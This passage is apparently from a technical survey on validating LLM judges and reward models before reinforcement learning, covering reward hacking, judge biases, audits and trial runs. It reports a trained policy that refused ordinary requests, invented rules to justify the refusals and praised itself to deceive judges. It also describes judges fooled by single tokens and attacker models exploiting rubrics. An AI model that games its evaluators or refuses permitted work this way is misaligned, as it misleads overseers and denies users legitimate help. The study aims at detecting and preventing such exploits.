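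### Answers outside the test

Suppose a judge ranks all of a policy's usual answers correctly but gives 9 points to a worthless string of characters. If the policy writes that string once in 10,000 answers, a test on 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of missing it. Even if the judge makes no serious error on 3,000 answers, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it makes such errors on fewer than one answer in a thousand.

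That bound is enough for static evaluation, but in training the size of the error matters more. If all the other answers score 6, the string has a 3-point advantage, and in the exponential model it makes up half of the policy's answers at a pressure of about 3.1. The mathematical judges that rewarded a lone opening brace had also been highly accurate on the policy's ordinary work. More testing on ordinary samples lowers the bound on how often an undiscovered error can occur, but it doesn't limit the error's size.

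### Why a perfect order of answers is not enough

Suppose the judge orders every possible answer correctly, but its score is the square of quality divided by ten. A policy that always writes answers of quality 6 gets an average score of 3.6. A policy that writes answers of quality 2 or 9 with equal chance gets (0.4 + 8.1) / 2 = 4.25, although its average quality is only 5.5. Training maximizes the average score, so it favors the second policy. The average depends on the distances between scores as well as on their order, and squaring stretches the distances at the top of the scale. A correlation test would barely reveal the problem, because the correlation between quality and the judge's score is 0.97 when quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10.

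Whether this distortion does harm depends on what the policy can control. If training can change the probability of each answer separately, the policy can drop the answers of quality 2 and keep those of quality 9. More generally, a score that always rises with quality can't have a negative covariance with it, so by the covariance identity, more pressure never lowers average quality in the exponential model. Best-of-n is also safe, because the candidate with the highest score is the best one. The distortion does harm when the policy can't separate good outcomes from bad ones. The policy may choose a bold approach to a problem when its outcome is still uncertain, or a change to its weights may improve the answers to some prompts and spoil others.

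*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when such a reversal is possible. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. For a judge's score and true quality to be unhackable, the judge may therefore give equal scores to two policies that differ in quality, but it may never score the worse one higher.

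Unhackability is a very strict requirement. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains every policy, including those that choose at random among answers, two reward functions are unhackable only if they put all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same average reward and so can't guide training. Looking only at policies that score well doesn't remove the restriction.

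The squared score shows why ordering answers correctly is not enough for this. A gamble between answers of quality 2 and 9 has a higher average quality than a certain 6 if the chance of the 9 is above 57%. It has a higher average squared score if that chance is above 42%. Between those two chances, the gamble gets the higher average score even though its average quality is lower. To rule out every such disagreement, the judge's score must give the same break-even chance as quality does for every set of three answers. The score must then equal quality times a positive constant, plus another constant.

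The restriction is looser when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a reward for only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A reward for only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. But if the robot can also act at random, even the two-room reward is hackable. It ranks always cleaning only the attic above always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time, although the owner values the first policy at 1 point and the second at 1.9. A language model is closer to the robot that can act at random, since training can shift the probability of an answer by small amounts.

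Nearly every judge fails this test, so failing it does little to predict how a particular training run will go. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative because it requires only that a harmful change exist, whether or not training would make it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) separates what a static test can measure from what happens under optimization. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy is hackable if optimizing it produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's four settings, which included a traffic simulator and RLHF, the correlation held for the base policy and broke down under optimization. In the simulator, the proxy was the cars' average speed and the true goal was a short total commute.

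Their threshold is lenient because it doesn't count lost improvement as hacking. If HealthBench measures true quality, the self-praise run of Wang, Hao and colleagues counts as hacking, because the model ended below its starting score. Their run with a bonus for particular words does not, because the model still improved, though less than it did without the bonus. To detect lost improvement, a developer has to compare the trained policy with one trained on a cleaner reward, and a cleaner reward is rarely available.

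### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A judge can also rank answers correctly but score them too close together to teach the policy much. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this using reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores across a policy's answers to a prompt. Policy gradient methods change a model's weights in small steps in the direction that raises the average reward. The paper's main theorem sets a minimum on the training time these methods need to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, whether measured by the judge's score or by true quality. The minimum grows with the inverse cube root of the starting policy's average reward variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes it ten times longer. When all the likely answers score about the same, the gradient is close to zero, and the proof shows that it can't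 grow quickly either.

Accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the judge puts in the right order, does not prevent this. A judge could give the likely answers scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, all in the right order, and give widely different scores only to answers that the policy almost never writes. In a simplified model where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow to raise true quality, while a reward that misorders almost every pair can raise it quickly by giving one good answer a much higher score than all the others.

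They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, standing in for true quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the mix of training pairs from the policy's own answers and from an existing dataset. They also made a version of ArmoRM with its scores squeezed closer together but in the same order. They then put all the rewards on a common overall scale.

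| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the learned reward models even raised true quality more than ArmoRM itself, although ArmoRM was the measure of true quality. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation comes from a small set of rewards that included the squeezed one, which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to raise true quality. They note that accuracy can relate to improvement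 differently in other sets. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

The less accurate rewards had only a temporary advantage. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could decline. Policies trained on accurate rewards also typically reached a given quality with less KL divergence from the starting policy. The longer the planned run, therefore, the more reason a developer has to favour accuracy over high variance.

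High reward variance is useful only if it comes from differences in quality. A bonus for self-praise also adds variance, but it makes the score rise faster without improving the answers. Razin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained several language models against public reward models. The reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it didn't produce the largest gain in true quality because it was inaccurate.

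Reward variance also depends on the policy, since a judge may separate one model's answers well and give another model's answers nearly equal scores. In the same experiments, which reward model improved true quality the most depended on the starting policy, and a single ranking of judges can't capture that. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO, even though GRPO divides by each group's spread, which should reduce the problem of low variance.

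### What ranking-based validation is good for

Testing a judge on rankings of models is still reasonable if ranking models is all it will do. The judge can then order some pairs of answers wrongly, as long as its errors average out or affect all the models about equally, and a comparison with human rankings tests this directly. Landesberg likewise considers overall agreement a suitable measure for comparing models across many prompts. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used a judge in this way for 30 months, testing nearly 60 models on a private bank of 220,000 exam questions. Each evaluation drew 1,000 questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The grading agreed with human experts 90% of the time, and the rankings hardly changed when the researchers drew new samples of questions.

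Such validation can still mislead if the measure of agreement is poor. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human verdicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 84.9% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.51, the highest of all the judges. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognize objectively correct answers. Two judges gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated the test, yet clearly favoured answers in a particular position.

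The judges' position bias matters less in training than its size suggests, because a policy can't choose where its answer appears and so can't learn to exploit the bias. Developers can also counter it by presenting each pair in both orders. But a policy can choose the length of its answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and the judges' verdicts, with correlations of about 0.01 or less, though they measured this on existing answers.

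Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a formal guarantee for judging fixed answers. Their method takes a batch of answers, makes random changes that shouldn't affect the grade, such as new formatting, and measures the root-mean-square shift in score. It then shrinks the scores towards a central value and adds a limited amount of random noise. This guarantees that the probability of a random change of the chosen kind moving the adjusted scores by more than a set tolerance is no higher than a set limit. On Arena-Hard-Auto, with four judges and a probability limit of 1%, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61 to 99% with the original rankings. The abstract gives the tolerance as 0.5, but the experimental settings give 0.05, which would be a much stronger guarantee.

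The guarantee limits how much irrelevant changes can affect a comparison, which is useful for a benchmark. It does not ensure that the scores are accurate, since a judge that gave every answer the same score would satisfy it. Feuer and colleagues state that it applies only to the fixed batch and the chosen kinds of change, plus unknown biases whose effects are no larger than the measured ones. In training, the policy generates a new batch at every step, so a guarantee for one batch does not cover the next.

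Even if a developer certifies each new batch, the guarantee concerns random changes, while training reinforces whichever changes raise the score most. Suppose one way of rewording an answer adds 3 points but appears in only one of 10,000 random changes, and the other changes have no effect. The root mean square shift is then 0.03, small enough for the guarantee to hold with a tolerance of 0.5 and a probability of 1%. A policy that learns this rewording gains the 3 points every time. Shrinking the scores does little to prevent this. If every score moves the same fraction of the way towards a common centre, the answers stay in the same order, and GRPO cancels the shrinkage when it divides by the group's spread. The added noise averages out over many answers, but the reward for the rewording remains.

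## Testing a judge before training, and what the tests predict

Before a long training run, a developer can test a judge in six main ways. From cheapest to most expensive, they are:

1. comparing its verdicts with existing labels
2. running it on a published bias benchmark
3. editing the policy's own answers to see how the scores change
4. searching for bad answers that score highly
5. choosing answers by best-of-n and grading the winners with a reference judge
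6. carrying out a short trial run

The first three tests use fixed answers, so they can find only the judge errors that those answers trigger. The search and best-of-n tests add selection pressure, but only the trial run lets the policy change in response to the judge.

### Agreement with labels

An agreement test needs only a set of answers with trusted scores or preferences. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked whether such a test predicts the result of training. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as smaller judges to reproduce those scores.

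Some of these judges output a score directly, while others reason in writing first. The researchers trained most of the reasoning judges to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning (distillation), then used reinforcement learning to reward scores close to the reference judge's. For comparison, they trained two others with reinforcement learning alone.

On 738 other answers, the 14B direct-scoring judge's agreement with the reference judge rose from 41.7 before fine-tuning to 87.8 after it. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

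The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) for up to 1,200 steps. During training, both the training judge and the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Fell as the policies exploited the training judge |
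| 14B, direct score, with rubrics | 89.7 | Same pattern |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Same pattern |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled, medium length | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled, long | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled, long | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Three of these judges agreed with the reference judge almost equally well (85.94, 85.99 and 85.99), yet they led to three different outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement in the table was among those the policies exploited. gpt-oss-120b wrote its rubrics, one for each prompt. Larger direct-scoring judges delayed the decline and raised the peak, but neither the largest one nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

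Agreement predicted the order of results among 8B judges that differed only in the length of reasoning they had learned to imitate. The judge with about 43 tokens of reasoning had an agreement of 79.9, and policies exploited it more severely than the judge with about 200 tokens, which had an agreement of 86.0. The judge with about 980 tokens had the highest agreement, 89.3, and produced the strongest policies. Agreement may therefore be a fair guide for comparing versions of one judge, but it was a poor guide for comparing different kinds of judges.

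The policies that appeared to succeed were also exploiting judge weaknesses. The Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge achieved the best result, but it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, justify the refusal with an invented rule and praise its own response. The researchers read 100 of its answers and found this strategy throughout. The reference judge accepted the invented rules even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this strategy.

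The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark.

Liu and colleagues found the same split with judges that compare two answers. A direct judge agreed with the reference judge on 90.0% of pairs and a reasoning judge on 94.8%. The Llama policy trained against the direct judge exploited it in the usual way, so its results under the reference judge got worse. The policy trained against the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again by writing text designed to mislead the judge.

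An agreement test can therefore show that a judge agrees with the reference judge on ordinary answers, but not how either will rate answers that training has shaped to be rated highly by them. The distilled judges may have learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, which would explain why one exploit worked on both. But the exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used to train them.

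### Checking the reasons as well as the verdicts

If a judge explains its verdicts, a developer can check the explanations too. *R-Align* (2026) compared two judges with nearly equal accuracy on three preference benchmarks. Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%, and RRM-32B, a specialised judge, scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. The study then trained a Qwen3-8B policy against each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on separate tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

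Gemini 3 Pro compared the judges' explanations with reference explanations to find cases where a judge chose the right answer for unsound reasons, such as criticising the other answer's style when its real flaw was a calculation error. Depending on the benchmark, these cases made up 37 to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20 to 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A judge that relies on style can do well on a benchmark where style and correctness go together, but a policy trained against that judge can then improve its style without becoming more correct.

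*R-Align* reports that judges' accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the results of the policies trained against them. When the researchers counted only correct verdicts with sound reasons, the correlation was 0.95. Making a judge more accurate didn't necessarily improve the policy. Rewarding a Qwen3-8B judge for correct verdicts alone raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained against it averaged 57.6 on tests after training, compared with 58.1 for a policy trained against the original judge.

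This evidence has two weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also did the comparisons, so the check may partly measure how closely a judge's reasoning resembles Gemini's, although the researchers compared Gemini's decisions with those of human annotators. The later tests also include Arena-Hard, on which the Llama policy did well by deception.

### Where benchmark scores predict results

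Benchmark scores predict results best when the judge will grade answers similar to those in the benchmark, as in best-of-n, where the candidates come from an unchanged policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) presents a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask a judge to pick the one right answer out of four. The paper tested 113 reward models on it and also had each model choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven other benchmarks. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average scores on the other seven. Scores on *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and resists being swayed by style, also correlated with best-of-n gains in code and mathematics.

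Some benchmarks predict even less. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which scores on the original RewardBench correlated with best-of-n results at between −0.4 and 0.4. For another benchmark, RMB, the correlations ranged from 0 to 0.7.

The link is weaker for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* used each of 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method than GRPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Low-scoring reward models tended to give worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave similarly good ones, averaging around 60. A developer could not have used the benchmark to choose between reward models in this range.

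Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy, although they still did well in best-of-n. They came from a different base model than the policy. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. The researchers therefore advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train their own from the policy's base model, instead of using the finished reward model. They say benchmark accuracy is necessary for good training but doesn't guarantee it. They report each run's best checkpoint, so their results don't show how badly a policy could deteriorate if training continued.

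Human votes provide another test. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, nine reward models each scored the same 16 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers used each model's scores to pair better answers with worse ones, then trained a separate copy of Llama on each model's set of pairs. They used DPO (direct preference optimization), which adjusts a policy directly on such pairs. Users of Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

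A reward model's accuracy on single pairs of answers predicted the votes best. Its agreement with human voters' ranking of 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with the votes. This supports the distinction between ranking models and ranking answers to one prompt. Four of the nine policies received slightly lower ratings than the untrained Llama, though the differences were within the margin of error.

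Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, which is a good reason to look at the worst category. But the correlation is uncertain, because an observed value of 0.80 across nine policies is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.96, and because it was the highest of many they computed. They also warn that they tested one base model and an offline training method, and that online reinforcement learning may need different properties in a judge.

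The best evidence that tests of a judge predict training results comes from tasks with checkable answers. *PRIME* (2026) benchmarks models that verify solutions in mathematics and engineering, and uses several of them as rewards in training. In a linear fit, the verifiers' benchmark accuracy explained 94% of the variance in results for 8B policies and 92% for 14B policies. However, high accuracy didn't prevent exploitation of the mathematical judges that Lyu and colleagues tested.

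Accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of an error depends on the starting policy. If the policy's average score is 0.5 and a judge wrongly gives a mediocre answer 0.2 instead of 0.3, training will usually make that answer rarer with either score. An error can even help when a policy often writes a mediocre answer that scores a little above the policy's average and seldom writes an excellent one. Policy gradient methods reinforce an answer in proportion to how often it occurs, so they can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A judge that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score can prevent this.

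Shang and colleagues therefore devised accuracy measures that account for how much each misordering would harm training. These usually predicted results after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were sometimes still weak. In their experiments, accuracy on the RewardBench 2 data correlated negatively with the results, which suggests testing a judge on prompts close to the training prompts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, follows a similar idea and reports higher correlations with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks.

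### Bias benchmarks and edited answers

Bias benchmarks test whether a judge changes its verdict when an irrelevant feature of an answer changes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues built one called JudgeBiasBench (*Toward robust LLM-based judges*, 2026), which covers 12 features, including length, citations, attractive formatting, confident tone and flattery. For each feature, they took 500 pairs of answers with human preferences and edited them to add that feature. A strong model then removed pairs where the edit had changed which answer was better.

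The benchmark counts only pairs that the judge originally ordered correctly, so that a changed verdict indicates bias rather than a lack of knowledge. For example, a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 makes an error, but it may not favour any irrelevant feature. This distinction helps in planning a training run, because developers can counter a bias towards citations by penalising or removing them, while a judge that lacks knowledge of the subject needs more of it or a reference answer.

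The share of verdicts that a bias changes is a poor measure of its danger in training. Suppose a feature adds 0.5 points to an answer's score. Adding it to the worse answer reverses the verdict only if the better answer leads by less than 0.5 points. If every gap in a benchmark were larger than that, the measured bias would be zero, but a policy in training would still earn the extra 0.5 points each time it used the feature.

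Editing the policy's own answers gives a more useful number. The developer adds or removes a suspected feature in a sample of answers, leaving everything else unchanged. The average change in the judge's score estimates the bonus for that feature. The developer can then use this estimate and the feature's base rate in the exponential model to roughly forecast the feature's spread. In that model, a bonus a tenth the size needs ten times the pressure to spread a feature equally far. Since real training algorithms scale rewards differently, the forecast is better for ranking suspected features than for predicting the step at which exploitation begins.

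*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale version of such editing. The researchers took answers to 4,500 questions and added favourable and unfavourable cues of seven kinds, such as a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful or that 87% had found it unhelpful. Four of the seven kinds left the wording of the answer itself unchanged. The seven judges heavily penalised unfavourable cues and reacted to favourable ones within a narrower range. Favourable cues are the greater concern in training, even if their effects are smaller, because a policy can easily add a claim that it has carefully revised its answer, while training would not reward it for writing that reviewers disliked the answer.

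Xu and colleagues also trained a simple predictor to identify, from a judge's internal activations, which answers would lose points because of an irrelevant cue. They tested this approach on three open-weight judges. Given a random pair of answers from three unseen benchmarks, one affected by the cue and one not, the predictor ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a predictor that used only the text. This could help locate a judge's weak spots without many edits. However, they trained it to predict undeserved losses, while a policy in training benefits from undeserved gains.

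Bias benchmarks and edited answers test a judge only on the features that somebody thought to include, and only at the levels found in ordinary answers. A judge that gives a small bonus for one citation may give a large bonus for forty.

### Why audits miss exploits

A sample of ordinary answers can easily miss a rare feature. If a fraction p of a policy's answers have it, a sample of n answers contains at least one such answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

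| Base rate | Chance that 1,000 answers include the feature | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 1% | 300,000 |

A training run samples far more answers than a typical audit. Liu and colleagues used batches of 1,024 for up to 1,200 steps, so their longest runs sampled at least 1.2 million answers. A feature that initially appears in 0.01% of answers would turn up about once every ten steps at first, and about 120 times in all even if it never became more common. If the judge rewards the feature, each appearance makes the next one more likely.

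Even an audit that contains the feature may not reveal it, because one overrated answer among 30,000 has almost no effect on an average. To find it, a developer has to compare the training judge's score with a reference judge's score for each answer and read the cases with the largest gaps.

Some exploits are so rare that they don't matter. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with one prompt, that errors on answers below a certain probability have little effect on training. But that threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the proof is much less reassuring for long runs.

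Combinations of features are rarer still. A benchmark with 12 features has 66 pairs and 220 triples, and testing each feature separately won't show whether two of them raise the score more when combined. The deceptive refusal combined several elements, including the refusal, the invented rule and the self-praise. If four elements each occur independently in 1% of answers, all four occur together in one answer in 100 million. But training can make the elements common one at a time if each raises the score a little.

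Finally, the answers in an audit set come from models that were not trained to score well with this judge. In the experiment with gpt-oss-120b, the answers used to measure agreement came from a pool of language models responding normally to ordinary prompts. Few such answers would contain an invented rule, so a judge's agreement on them can be high even if it would accept one. Collecting more answers from the same pool would measure agreement more precisely, but it would not make invented rules much more likely to appear.

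### Searching for bad answers that score highly

A developer can construct a rare exploit instead of waiting for one to appear. The easiest way is to give the judge a list of worthless answers and see which ones it accepts. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that many judges accepted answers consisting of only a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that usually introduces reasoning, even though the judges were comparing answers with a known correct solution. These judges included leading commercial models as well as small ones.

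An untrained policy might never give such an answer, so an agreement test would miss the problem. Trying a few dozen worthless strings on the judge takes almost no effort, and any that pass reveal a serious flaw. The researchers reduced this flaw by adding truncated model outputs to the judges' training data as examples of wrong answers. The resulting judges resisted these strings and kept their performance on standard tests. But testing a fixed list of strings can't show that a judge will resist others.

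A search that takes more compute has a capable language model write bad answers for the judge. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) used this method to test rubrics written by language models. They made 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to point this out. For each task, one model writes a rubric. A second model, the attacker, sees the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as highly as possible. A third uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest one. A fourth checks the attacker's answer against a list of rules about what the evidence allows. If the answer breaks the rules and still scores at least as well as the honest one, the rubric counts as exploited.

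One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials of prevention, so it doesn't support any exact probability. But one criterion in the rubric gave full credit for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials meant no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

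Eleven rubric writers each produced exploitable rubrics for 8 to 26% of 150 tasks, and for 36 to 98% of 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty. The researchers also wrote rubrics for these 45 tasks from the lists of permitted and forbidden claims, and the attacker exploited none of those rubrics. So judges can grade such tasks safely, at least against this attacker, if the rubric contains the right rules.

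A generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers was exploitable on 64% of the difficult tasks. Rubrics from seven of the eleven writers were exploitable at least as often. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which unsupported claim to make. Adding a general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the exploitation rate for all three writers they tested, but it remained between 22 and 49%.

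The results also varied between rubrics that the same model wrote for the same task. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, and on 27 tasks the attacker exploited some of the six but not others. A developer therefore has to test the rubrics that the training run will use, because testing other rubrics written by the same model gives only weak evidence about any particular one.

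The measured exploitation rate also depends on which model does the final check. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the model that decided whether an answer broke the rules. The rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two models also flagged all 15 answers that Claude flagged, but all three used the same lists of rules, and an audit found some omissions in those lists. A search is therefore better for finding examples that a person can examine than for estimating how often a judge will fail.

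If a search finds an exploit, a high-scoring bad answer exists, but training may not reach it. The attacker sees the rubric and is told to ignore honesty, while a policy in training normally gets neither the rubric nor that instruction and has to find the exploit by chance. A failed search is less conclusive, because a different attacker or more optimization might have succeeded.

### Best-of-n with a reference judge

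Best-of-n tests the judge on answers that the policy already produces. The training judge picks one of n answers to each prompt, and a reference judge scores the pick. Repeating this with more candidates shows whether stronger selection keeps improving quality. The best reference is a mechanical check of correctness, where one exists. The Preference Proxy Evaluations experiments used up to 32 candidates and checked the selected answers automatically. On a set of programming tasks, many reward models showed over-optimization, choosing correct answers less often as the number of candidates grew.

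Qin and colleagues also tried this gentler kind of selection, and it made the rubrics look much safer. A Claude Opus model wrote one rubric for each of 18 of the difficult tasks, and a Claude Sonnet model, which didn't see the rubric, wrote five answers to each task. On five tasks, all the answers broke the rules, so no judge could have chosen an honest one. On the other 13, the highest-scoring answer was always honest. Over all 18 tasks, selection by rubric gave a rule-breaking answer 27.8% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random selection.

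The rubrics therefore improved honesty under mild pressure, although the attacker had exploited rubrics on many of the same kinds of task. These results are compatible because the attacker searched for the worst answer the rubric would reward, while the policy produced only five ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning starts with ordinary answers but can end up producing ones like the attacker's.

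The null result also comes from only 13 tasks, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. Qin and colleagues point out that they tested one rubric writer, one policy and only five candidates. They don't conclude that exploitation requires an adversary, and they did no reinforcement learning with the rubrics.

Sampling more candidates helps, but a best-of-n test can still miss rare exploits. If a feature has a base rate of 0.01%, at most 0.32% of the answers selected from 32 candidates can contain it. Each group would need about 6,900 candidates for half of the groups to include even one such answer. A successful best-of-n test therefore shows that the judge handles the policy's common answers well, but it doesn't test answers that become common only after many updates. It also missed the problem with reward models from a different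 base model, which did well in best-of-n but poorly in PPO.

### A short trial run

A trial run trains the intended policy for a limited number of steps, using the intended prompts, judge and training method. The developer can see which features become more common in the policy's outputs, and an early change in a feature's odds may predict later problems.

A trial training run takes much more compute than the other tests. Liu and colleagues trained with a reasoning judge for 1,200 steps, which took 64 GPUs about 120 hours, or about 7,680 GPU hours. A 100-step trial in the same setup would take about 640 GPU hours. Half of the GPUs ran the judge, so a judge that needs less compute would reduce the total considerably.

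A short trial can also stop before the exploit becomes visible. In the runs with distilled reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies had found an effective strategy by then. A 300-step trial would have shown only gradual progress. The self-praise bonus that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted also took more than 450 steps to produce a sharp rise. If a trial shows exploitation, the developer has good reason to change the judge before the full run, but a trial that shows none is only weak evidence that a longer run would avoid it.

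Fixing the first exploit that a trial reveals may not be enough. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues saw policies write text aimed at the judge. They added a rule against it to the judge's instructions and marked more clearly where the answer began and ended. The policies in the main experiment still learned to deceive the judge, so a developer who changes a judge after a trial has to test the new version too.

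The developer also has to read some of the answers after training, because an exploit that was too rare to find beforehand can now be in almost every answer. The deceptive Llama policy scored well with the training judge, with the reference judge and on Arena-Hard, but a person who asked it for a 350-word essay would have received a refusal.

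## Choosing a judge by accuracy and by how much a policy can exploit it

Suppose a developer has to choose between two judges for questions that have right and wrong answers. Judge A gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of answers. Judge B errs only by giving full credit to any answer containing a certain phrase. The phrase appears in 1% of the policy's answers, all of them wrong. Judge A is therefore 90% accurate and judge B is 99% accurate.

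If a policy gets a fraction q of its answers right, judge A gives it an average score of 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. A policy can raise this score only by getting more answers right. Judge B gives the full score of 1 to a policy that puts the phrase in every answer and gets none right, while judge A gives that policy 0.1.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. It concludes that an error's harm depends less on how often the error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

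### Random errors slow learning

Judge A's errors still shrink the average difference in score between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.8. In general, this difference is 1 minus the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that get credit) minus the false negative rate (the share of right answers that get none). If the difference is zero, the policy learns nothing about correctness, and if it is negative, training makes the policy worse.

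In GRPO, the harm from a judge's errors also depends on how hard the prompt is. In a large group where half the answers are right, judge A's errors reduce the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers by 20%. If only 5% are right, the errors halve the gap, because giving credit to some of the many wrong answers widens the spread of scores, and GRPO divides by that spread.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on simple programming tasks with unit tests as the judge, and reversed some of the test results at random. When they reversed all the results in 20% of the groups of answers, the policy's score late in training was within 1 percentage point of its score with correct rewards, though the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing the results of 10% of individual answers did more damage, lowering the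 best score from 0.900 to 0.864. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so on average it only weakens the training signal. Reversing one answer's result also changes the mean and spread used to calculate the other answers' advantages.

Some policies tolerate much more reward noise than others. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. They also point out that a delay can become a permanent loss if the run has a fixed length or a KL penalty.

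### Why wrongly granted credit is more dangerous

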